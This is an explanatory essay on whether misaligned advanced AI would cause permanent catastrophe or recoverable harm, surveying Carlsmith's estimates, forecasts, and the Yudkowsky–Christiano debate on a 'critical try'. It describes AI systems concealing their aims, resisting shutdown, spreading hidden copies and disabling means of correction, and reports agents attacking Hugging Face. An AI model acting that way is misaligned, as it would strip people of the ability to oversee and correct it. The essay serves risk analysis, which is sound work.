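# Would misaligned advanced AI cause permanent catastrophe or harm that humans could correct?

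## What counts as unrecoverable, and what the dispute turns on

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Many researchers expect some advanced AI systems to be misaligned, but they disagree about what would follow. Some expect a permanent catastrophe, in which humans die out or lose control of their future for good. Others expect harm that people could notice, stop and repair, even if it were severe and the repair took years.

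Whether people could recover from AI failures determines which safety methods can work. Airliners became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and engineers changed the designs. That approach works only if people survive the failure and can still change something. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it cannot work for dangers to the whole human future, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. People would have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, came to the same view in *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of such dangers, writing that they "allow no second chances". But if AI failures would leave people able to respond, insisting on getting everything right in advance gives up a lot for little benefit, and monitoring and repair deserve more of the effort.

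### Why a misaligned AI might seek power

An AI could be dangerous without hating people. Suppose someone gives an AI agent the goal of proving as many theorems as possible. More computers, and money to buy them, would help it do that. It can't prove theorems while switched off, so it also has a reason to prevent shutdown. Almost any other final goal would make the same intermediate goals useful, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. In a book excerpt that Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), Ord added that humans would predictably interfere, which gives a capable system a reason to hide its aims until people can no longer resist.

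Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend this argument as credible, without claiming it is established. They take two objections seriously. The first is that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, so trying to dominate humanity might not be worth the effort. They reply that it would take little effort for a system far superior to humans, and that a fast enough AI could do its specialized work and gather power as well. The second is that trained systems may not have one goal that they maximize. Training might instead produce a bundle of habits, each triggered by a particular kind of situation. They answer that an AI able to do every kind of intellectual work would almost certainly be able to plan, and a planner can recognize that power is useful.

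They discuss AI that outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive abilities, which is close to what other writers call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also explicitly assume that such an AI would be able to dominate humanity. A motive to take over leads to a takeover only if that assumption holds, and much of the dispute is about whether it ever would.

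### Existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The Precipice* lists three forms: extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilization and cannot rebuild it; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. Arguments about AI most often concern a case of unrecoverable dystopia called permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose any real influence over the future. The label is not Ord's own.

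The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a disaster is unrecoverable. A pandemic that killed half of all people would cause about four billion deaths, far more than any event in history, but it would leave about as many people as were alive in 1974. If the survivors kept farms, libraries and working governments in enough places, they could rebuild, perhaps within a few centuries. Bostrom calls such disasters "endurable", though he notes that this does not mean acceptable. His examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade.

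Harm could be unrecoverable even if nobody died. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", which Ord mentions as an example of disempowerment, robots meant to serve people and guard them from harm take over every activity that carries any risk. People end up safe, idle and unable to switch the robots off. If no later generation could ever change this arrangement, humanity would have lost its future as surely as in a collapse.

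### Loss of control

Governments and safety researchers more often speak of loss of control, and the usual definitions include both harm that humans could correct and harm that they could not. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a loss-of-control scenario, nobody controls what at least one general-purpose AI system is doing, and bringing it back under control would be "extremely costly or impossible". A loss of control that takes ten years and trillions of dollars to undo fits this definition but is correctable, while one that nobody can ever undo is permanent. If a permanent loss encompasses humanity's whole future, it is an existential catastrophe.

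Gruetzemacher builds a framework on this split. Extremely costly cases call for a response that starts with containment, then moves to removing the threat and recovering from the damage. Containment means stopping an AI system from acting or spreading further, even if some copies remain. In impossible cases, only prevention helps. Gruetzemacher's proposals include hardware that makes autonomous systems depend on cryptographic authorization, and human-controlled physical shutdown mechanisms for energy infrastructure. He thinks enough measures of this kind would turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones. If he is right, whether an AI disaster is permanent depends partly on what people build beforehand, not only on the AI's abilities.

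*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the term differently, reserving it for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", whether people cede control passively or AI systems undermine it. But whether a path is clear depends on what people can see at the time, so an event could meet this definition in its first week and prove recoverable in its second.

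Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, rated twelve scenarios from the literature on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. From this they derived three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The scheme is useful for separating an ordinary malfunction from an emergency. It fits the Williamson case poorly because Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence and set disempowerment aside as too uncertain, which leaves no natural place for a prosperous world in which humans have lost all influence.

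### The questions that decide the matter

An argument for permanent catastrophe has to show how a first failure would lead to a final outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break this path into stages. An AI system creates a hazard, the harm spreads widely, human attempts to intervene fail, and then recovery fails. Each stage needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

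Sienicki and Sienicki also put the last stage into a formula. Let *p* be the chance of an AI-related disaster on the scale of civilization, and let *Q* be the chance that humanity, given such a disaster, still avoids every permanent outcome. The risk of permanent catastrophe by this route is then *p* × (1 − *Q*). In a made-up example, two people agree that *p* is 20 percent but disagree about *Q*. If one puts *Q* at 95 percent, the risk is 1 percent; if the other puts it at 10 percent, the risk is 18 percent. A separate term covers permanent outcomes that arrive without any such disaster.

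Current evidence bears mainly on the early stages, and the case for the later stages still rests mostly on argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes evidence that today's systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios as a whole, and recommends that regulators keep monitoring the components that could enable them. These findings are compatible, since real signs of the first stage don't establish that the later ones would follow.

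Most of that argument depends on eight questions. An answer that rules out one route to permanent catastrophe may leave another possible.

1. Could an AI gain a decisive strategic advantage? This is a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. A takeover, in which AI systems seize control by force, deception or accumulated influence, needs such a position to succeed. An attempt without it might do great damage, but it would fail and leave people able to respond. In the Nautilus excerpt Ord points to a precedent, the rise of humans from a minor species of under a million to control over the planet. It is a loose one, since that rise took many thousands of years and no other species could see it coming.

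2. Would failures show first? A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger. Weak misaligned systems would probably supply some, because they would attempt things they could not carry off. A more capable system might behave well until it expected to win, and then the absence of incidents would tell people very little.

3. Would lessons from weaker systems carry over? Developers can test their safety methods on systems too weak to take over. The first system that could take over is a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt, and by then the methods have never faced the condition that matters. How much this should worry anyone depends on how closely that system resembles the ones before it.

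4. Would people act on the lessons? Ord, whom Axios quoted in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), thinks that trial and error works only while people "can still feel the sting of the last error", often no longer than a couple of election cycles. False alarms can do harm too. Stix and colleagues fear that if officials apply the term "loss of control" to minor malfunctions, the public will come to see the serious version as remote and speculative.

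5. Could people stop an AI that has spread? The case to consider is a rogue deployment, AI agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Ord imagines thousands of hidden backup copies on insecure computers and concludes that such an AI would be practically impossible to destroy. Gruetzemacher sets a lower bar for the first response, since copies may survive as long as they cannot operate freely. He also warns that dormant copies could start up again when people relax the containment. Much then depends on how long a society could endure the shutdown of its own networks or power, which is a matter of resilience, its capacity to absorb damage, keep working and recover.

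6. Could an AI kill everyone, and would it? Ability and motive need separate answers. Humans live on every continent and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so a disaster that destroyed every large city would still leave the task unfinished. An AI with the means might also have no reason to finish it, or might have some reason to keep people alive. Human survival alone would not make the outcome correctable, because the survivors could still be powerless.

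7. Would its hold last? Lock-in is a state of affairs that those who hold power can preserve indefinitely. The decade-long Reich in Bostrom's example counts as endurable because it ends. Human tyrannies do end, since rulers die, officials defect and rivals invade. An AI need not age, and its officials might be copies of itself. But copies can develop faults, and other AI systems could be rivals, so permanence needs an argument here as much as anywhere.

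8. Could humans lose control with no single event? People might hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take any of them back. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Gruetzemacher classes it among the extremely costly cases, where recovery remains possible. Sienicki and Sienicki give the loss of authority its own sequence, which becomes permanent only when every realistic means of restoring human influence has gone. On this route there may be no attack to detect and no rogue system to contain, and people could pass the point of no return while everything still appeared to work.

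## Carlsmith's six premises and other estimates of the last step

Most people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe give only a total, which doesn't show how much of it depends on humans failing to recover from a disaster. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated that part separately in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

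The premises concern AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
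|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
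| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 5 is that humans fail to correct the disaster described in premise 4. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, *p* would be 13.5 percent and 1 − *Q* would be 38 percent, which is Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 5 times his 95 percent for premise 6. If permanent disempowerment were certain once the damage passed a trillion dollars, his total would be 12.8 percent instead of 5.1. His figures also imply that a trillion-dollar AI disaster by 2070 is more likely to leave humanity in power, or able to regain it, than to disempower it permanently, with an 8.1 percent chance of the first outcome.

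### Why Carlsmith chose 40 percent

A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, by an estimate Carlsmith cites. He thought a trillion dollars of damage fell far short of the disempowerment of everyone, especially if AI improved gradually. But he also thought that a world that had let AI do that much damage would be in serious trouble. It might recover, but he wasn't confident that it would. He reached 40 percent by weighing these considerations, not by calculation.

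One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope is that an AI would need computing power, money and probably factories or human helpers to gain power on a large scale, and it would have to get them while people were trying to stop it. A system could outperform any single worker and still lose to a large organization with well-behaved AI of its own. Another reason is that each serious failure would give people grounds to recall products, pass laws or sign treaties. He notes that well-known nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than was good for them.

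Carlsmith gives several reasons why this might not be enough. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will catch. Incidents could also become rarer only because more capable systems had learned which attempts people would stop. And some companies or governments might press on even if everyone knew the danger. He compares this to climate change, which kept getting worse after scientists began to agree about it in the 1980s.

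In one of his scenarios, a large failure that humans could otherwise have repaired leads to a permanent one. An AI with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release because an open attempt to gain power would fail. If other misaligned systems then threw society into disorder, people would be less able to resist, and the attempt might become worth making.

Humans might also end up sharing power with an AI system, an outcome between correction and disempowerment. This could happen if people were unable to remove the system, or unwilling to because getting rid of its copies would mean shutting down the internet. Carlsmith questions whether such an arrangement would last, since the AI would still have reasons to gain more power.

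These reasons support a figure well away from 0 and 100 percent, but they don't favor 40 percent over 25 or 60. With the other premises fixed, changing the fifth premise's probability by ten percentage points changes the total by about 1.3 points. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He gave no new figures for the individual premises in the note, so it is unclear from the note whether he had become more pessimistic about correction.

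The first two premises look much more likely in late 2026 than they did in 2021, because companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If both are certain and the other four figures stay the same, the overall probability is 9.9 percent.

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the argument, and they disagreed widely. The philosopher Christian Tarsney put the total at 3.5 percent. He thought the trillion-dollar failures less likely than Carlsmith did, at 40 percent, but their growth into permanent disempowerment slightly more likely, at 50 percent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, put the total at about 77 percent. He gave a 95 percent chance of catastrophe once anyone had deployed systems of this kind, which leaves almost no chance of correction. Some reviewers put the total below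 1 percent. One of them expected correction to be much easier than Carlsmith did, because a dangerous system would not emerge in isolation. This reviewer thought catastrophe would require either a sudden leap in capability or many AI systems keeping up a deception together for a long time.

### Bentham's Bulldog's near miss

The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation when reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply, after checking with the blogger that he had understood the calculation. It consists of five ways in which humanity might escape, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

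1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10 percent).
2. Ordinary training turns out to make them safe enough (70 percent).
3. Researchers find better methods in time, and developers use them (70 percent).
4. AI has a near miss, and people respond by shutting it down and banning it (60 percent).
5. AI proves unable to kill or otherwise disempower everyone (20 percent).

Catastrophe happens only if all five fail. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog considers this number horrifying, though he regards himself as an optimist. Without the 0.4 for the near miss, the chance would be 6.5 percent.

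Bentham's Bulldog and Carlsmith are closer on the last step than in their totals, which are 2.6 and 5.1 percent. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of permanent catastrophe at 32 percent (0.4 × 0.8) once misaligned superintelligence exists. Carlsmith's comparable figure is 38 percent, though he assumes that great damage has already happened. Most of the difference in their totals comes from their estimates for the earlier steps.

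Bentham's Bulldog expects a near miss because AI would have dangerous aims before it had the power to achieve them. He expects people would then react as they did to the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He told Harms that the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be enough to cause a shutdown.

Harms accepts that AI would be frightening for a period before it was strong enough to win, but he doubts that fear would lead to a ban in time. For a near miss to save humanity, he says, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is only 33 percent. To reach 60 percent overall, each would need a chance of about 90 percent. Using 33 percent as the chance that a near miss saves humanity raises Bentham's Bulldog's total from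 2.6 to a little over 4 percent.

Harms also thinks Chernobyl is a poor precedent, because many countries kept their nuclear plants and some are still building new ones. He expects governments to respond to an AI disaster by closing civilian projects and racing each other with state-run ones. Such a strong response to a warning shot could still make the next failure worse.

### Whether multiplying many steps understates the risk

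Harms's list of five conditions was partly a joke, because he was using Bentham's Bulldog's own method against him. Yudkowsky calls the usual mistake in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone divides an event into enough steps and gives each a middling probability, almost anything comes out improbable. People also tend to overlook other routes to the same result, and they struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened when estimating the later ones.

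That last difficulty is easy to miss because multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose two safeguards each fail half the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail 25 percent of the time. But suppose half of all governments are careless, and each safeguard fails 90 percent of the time under a careless government and 10 percent under a careful one. Each safeguard still fails half the time on average, but both fail 41 percent of the time. If one safeguard fails, the chance that the other fails is therefore 82 percent, not 50.

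Carlsmith's fifth premise needs this kind of adjustment. He expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, so a world that reached such a failure would have responded badly to them, and its people would probably be worse than average at responding to the next one. But a disaster that large could prompt the strong response that smaller ones hadn't. Carlsmith took both possibilities into account, though nobody can check whether his 40 percent estimate weights them correctly.

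Harms finds a clearer mistake in Bentham's Bulldog's third step. Some of the methods it relies on, such as using reinforcement learning to shape an AI's drives, are part of the ordinary training that the calculation has already assumed failed. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did account for the earlier failures, and that people can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things a doom scenario requires. The same objection applies to Harms's own list. A disaster frightening enough for everyone to notice would also make people more likely to unite, so if each condition has an 80 percent chance on its own, 33 percent is probably too low for all of them together.

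Carlsmith knew of the problem and restated his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product was again about 5 percent. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he had already settled on his answer and, as he admits, was used to thinking in six premises. He also describes his total as a lower bound, since AI systems could gain power in ways that don't fit every premise, and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

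Harms's proposed version keeps only two steps: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, things might still turn out well. A ban that followed a warning shot would count as not building it. This avoids some of the double counting but no longer shows how much of anyone's optimism depends on people responding well to a failure.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's argument, objected to Carlsmith's question of whether catastrophe will happen. Lifland would rather ask whether the world will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If it never does, each successful correction only gives people time before the next failure.

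### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival. The three philosophers ask how humanity could last the next few thousand years, and describe four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientists never manage to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** very powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying people.
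- **Oversight:** some powerful AI does have the goal of destroying people, but humans reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity fails to survive only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. With a 90 percent chance each, the risk is 0.01 percent, and with a 10 percent chance each, it is about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that only someone very confident in at least some of the stories can put the risk below 5 percent. They count humanity as surviving even if AI governs, provided it leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, so their figures leave out some cases of permanent disempowerment.

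A cultural plateau may depend on correcting a failure, but a technical plateau and alignment don't. Humanity might ban the research after careful thought, or because AI systems argued for a ban. But Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban, because a shared shock could convince governments of the danger and give them an obvious point on which to agree.

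Small accidents are likely to happen but unlikely to lead to a ban, while the largest might leave nobody able to impose one. For an accident to lead to a ban, people would also have to see that AI was the cause and that developers couldn't prevent a repeat with a small change. The record from other technologies is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. None of the successful precedents has lasted close to a thousand years.

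On this route, preventing one accident could lead to a worse one later. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody calls for a ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers should also prepare to turn an accident, or a near accident, into political action, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

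Oversight depends on correction most of all, because people would have to catch every dangerous system, every time. If the chance of a fatal miss is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one over 1,000 years is 63 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could keep the risk low enough for long, since human supervisors overlook things and shutdown switches can fail. AI could help improve the safeguards, but they expect periods when new abilities advance faster than the protection. Their objection is strong against a claim of perfect safety for thousands of years, but it is weaker over a few decades or if the yearly risk falls quickly enough.

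### Forecasts that separate catastrophe, takeover and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is still the most careful attempt to separate catastrophe from extinction, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions and tried to persuade each other. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1 percent and 0.4 percent.

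Both groups apparently expected humans to survive most AI catastrophes. But the survivors might have no power, and a takeover that killed few people would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI also ranged from just under one in a million to 37 percent, even after excluding the top and bottom 5 percent and the few people who answered zero. The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, and the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress.

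Survey questions about AI often combine extinction and disempowerment. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of one or the other was 5 percent. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked upcoming attendees a similar question. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Some didn't count the loss of human power as disempowerment if human values continued to shape the future. Most of these respondents work on such risks because they already think them serious, so their median is weak evidence of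 what experts in general believe.

In 2023, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI able to replace human labor, either from a takeover or from another cause, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period. That figure combines takeover (22 percent), mass death from other causes (9 percent) and other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia (15 percent).

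Christiano's split suggests that extinction is the wrong measure of whether people could recover. He thought the world was fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover, because he saw no outside feedback that would bring things back on course. The 9 percent is the least certain part of his total. It refers to the death of more than half of humanity, which survivors might recover from. Christiano later said he had loosely treated it as equal to extinction. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day.

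Christiano counted every takeover as irreversible, so his 22 percent includes no separate estimate of whether people could later undo one. He called all these figures best guesses, said only one was really related to his work, and advised readers not to defer to any of them.

These estimates help identify where people disagree. Soares and Carlsmith, for example, differ greatly over whether humans could stop a dangerous system after it was deployed, and evidence about containment or how governments respond to accidents could bring them closer. But the estimates can't establish who is right. No AI failure has yet done a trillion dollars of damage, so there is no record of how often humans recover from one, and agreement among forecasters who share the same assumptions doesn't replace that record. The estimates also depend on what forecasters expect people to do. Christiano assigned 15 percentage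 points of his 22 percent estimate to AI systems that humans build, rather than systems that later AI builds. He would have raised that 15 percent to about 50 if nobody tried to prevent a takeover.

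## The argument that humanity gets only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, that people can't wait to see how often humans recover from AI disasters, because the worst disaster would leave nobody able to learn from it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he wrote that most of the danger comes from having to get it right on the first critical try.

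### The steps of the argument

1. Developers can study weak AI systems safely. If one turns out to be misaligned, people are still alive and in control, and they can change the design.
2. Sooner or later, someone will run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned.
3. If that system is misaligned, nobody will get to learn from the failure and try again.
4. The dangerous system will differ from the weak ones in ways that affect whether safety methods work.
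5. Developers therefore need methods that keep working in conditions where nobody has been able to try them.

Yudkowsky argues that building only weak systems wouldn't avoid the problem, because somebody else would build a stronger one. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. He also doesn't think the dangerous level is far off. In his view, a system would reach it if it could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or get onto the internet and pay someone to assemble a weapon it had designed.

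The fourth step needs the most support. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, so it may have behaved well in tests that never gave it the opportunity that matters. Some problems might not appear in weaker systems, and others might return after a first fix. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that deliberately acts more aligned than it is. He reasons that if this problem appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will appear only after it, when the system may already be hiding things. He bases this figure on his assumption about timing, not on a count of known problems.

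Researchers could try to produce a stronger system's problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, but only if they predicted every dangerous problem, reproduced each one accurately and found solutions that still worked on the stronger system.

He thinks people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also thinks that with a textbook from a century in the future, developers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doubts that anyone will meet even that low standard on the first try.

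### Viking 1, the Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He thought many AI researchers had misunderstood him, so he explained the idea using three failures unrelated to AI.

Nobody could travel to Mars to repair the Viking 1 lander, so NASA's engineers designed it to accept new software by radio. By November 1982, after six years on the surface, its battery was wearing out, and NASA sent an update to protect it. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander couldn't receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

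A means of correcting mistakes is useful only against mistakes that leave it working. Viking's software disabled the antenna by accident, and nobody could reach the lander to repair it. For an AI system, the means of correction include retraining, human monitoring and the ability to switch it off, and a misaligned AI could have a reason to disable all of these. The example also gives some grounds for hope, because careful checks can protect the means of correction even if nobody can reach the machine. One reader asked, for instance, why NASA hadn't caught the error by testing the update on a replica on Earth.

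The loss of the Mars Observer shows how hard it is to do something new. NASA launched the probe in 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked through a valve and collected in the pipes during eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics, but its tests had not reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in space. Yudkowsky adds that engineers understood the probe far better than anyone understands the inside of a modern AI system.

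He thinks the mission would have failed much sooner without NASA's experience. A former aerospace engineer who replied to *Irretrievability* gave failure rates for cubesats, which are small satellites built from off-the-shelf parts. Until about 2009, roughly half either never made contact from orbit or went silent within days. The share later fell to around 20 percent. The engineer thinks most of the improvement came from companies launching many copies of the same design, and from beginners buying parts that had already flown. Experience carried over well when the new satellite closely resembled the old ones.

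Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line as an example of ruin. France began building these border forts in 1929, using lessons from the First World War, and left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Its generals expected a German army to need at least three days to get through the forest, enough time to move French troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell without a chance to go back and build the forts differently.

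Yudkowsky imagines a French official objecting that France would have many tries, since it would fight many battles and the invasion would take time. He answers that a project can have room for small mistakes and still be unable to recover from failing as a whole. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but it usually can't survive bankruptcy. The German battalions arrived gradually, but France couldn't rebuild its defenses between one battalion and the next. One reader pointed out that the argument depends on how quickly people can respond. Forts take years to build, but governments might be able to stop AI training partway through a slower disaster.

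Another reader disputed the history, citing military historians to argue that France had built the line to steer a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it, and that this part of the plan worked. The French army then lost because another German force came through the Ardennes behind it. That makes the forts a poorer example of preparing for the previous war, though France still had no second chance to stop the invasion.

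France eventually recovered, with its undefeated allies helping to drive the Germans out in 1944. An existential catastrophe would leave no such allies, so the Maginot Line illustrates only part of what Yudkowsky fears. Germany also had only one chance for its plan to work, and it succeeded, so having only one try doesn't make failure likely.

An AI attempting a takeover might have only one try too. If people caught it, they could shut it down and look for others like it. But participants in the discussion under *Irretrievability* suggested ways an AI could get more chances. If it released a pathogen that didn't spread, people might never notice the attempt. Companies might also hide embarrassing incidents or treat them as ordinary security failures, and later systems could then learn from the earlier ones' mistakes.

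### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's original list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn about alignment beforehand. He says Yudkowsky often conflates having one critical try with being unable to learn before it. Christiano argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures, try out solutions and measure how well they understand how AI systems work internally. He thinks having one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for science, because companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, and so nothing forces them to act on what researchers learn until it is too late.

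Christiano also doubts that AI will jump suddenly from weak to dangerous. Developers can keep training and checking AI as its abilities grow, so each safety method only has to work on a system slightly stronger than the last. He expects training to expose hidden abilities, because it rewards impressive results and an AI that held back would do worse. By the time an AI could design advanced nanotechnology, people would have seen earlier systems do something almost as impressive.

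AI companies have since released a long series of gradually stronger models, much as he expected. But this doesn't show that a system's behavior will change gradually. Yudkowsky compares the problem to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars after seeing how they handled ten dollars. Even if the person hasn't changed, the temptation is greater. Training that brings out an AI's abilities wouldn't necessarily reveal what it would do if it had a real chance to take over.

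Another participant in the discussion made a similar point about nuclear weapons. Suppose physicists fear that a bomb of a certain size will ignite the atmosphere. If they first test one a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, each success gives them little evidence about the full-size bomb. Small steps make the last one safer only if there is reason to think the danger would appear in an earlier step.

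Christiano thinks deception would appear in weaker systems, where people can study it. He says it doesn't matter much if other problems stay hidden until people solve deception, because if they fail to prevent it, they die anyway, and if they succeed, they can study whatever remains. This answers Yudkowsky's point about problems that appear late, as long as the solution keeps working in stronger systems and developers leave enough time to study the remaining problems.

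Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, agreed with much of this but wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky's emphasis on the first critical try downplayed what people could learn from noncritical failures. For example, AI systems might try to deceive people before becoming any good at it, which would give researchers several chances to work on the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a failure that also left people able to investigate.

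When *Irretrievability* appeared, a reader collected these replies and said they misrepresented Yudkowsky. According to the reader, Yudkowsky had never said that people could learn nothing in advance, only that they wouldn't learn enough. Another participant gave an example in which Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent, and Bob tells her that she is underestimating how much selling paintings helps with rent. Bob may be right, but Alice still doesn't know whether she can pay.

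The defense is accurate about the 2026 essay, which credits earlier probes for how far the Mars Observer got. It is less accurate about *AGI Ruin*, the text the critics were answering. *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but most of its list argues that this information won't help enough, so Marks had reason to say that it downplayed trial and error.

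In the same discussion, Marks restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can reduce this chance substantially by preparing with weaker systems. They can do safety research on those systems, use them as research assistants and strengthen the world's defenses. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time and how closely those systems resemble the next ones. The process ends when a catastrophe happens or when people hand the work to AI systems they can rely on to manage it from then on.

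By this point the two sides disagreed mainly about how much preparation would help. Marks said the essay gave him no reason to change his estimate. Yudkowsky's examples can't provide such a reason, because a failed Mars probe doesn't show how often a method that works on one AI system will work on its successor.

### When a critical try is dangerous

Carlsmith pointed out that people make critical tries all the time. When he sips from a new bottle of water, he is relying on it not to be poisoned, and if he is wrong he won't get to learn from the mistake. He drinks it anyway because poison is so unlikely. A small scientific experiment near a supervolcano would be a critical try for all of humanity if it had a remote chance of setting off an eruption. By definition, every existential risk allows no learning from failure, but most such tries are harmless because failure is so unlikely.

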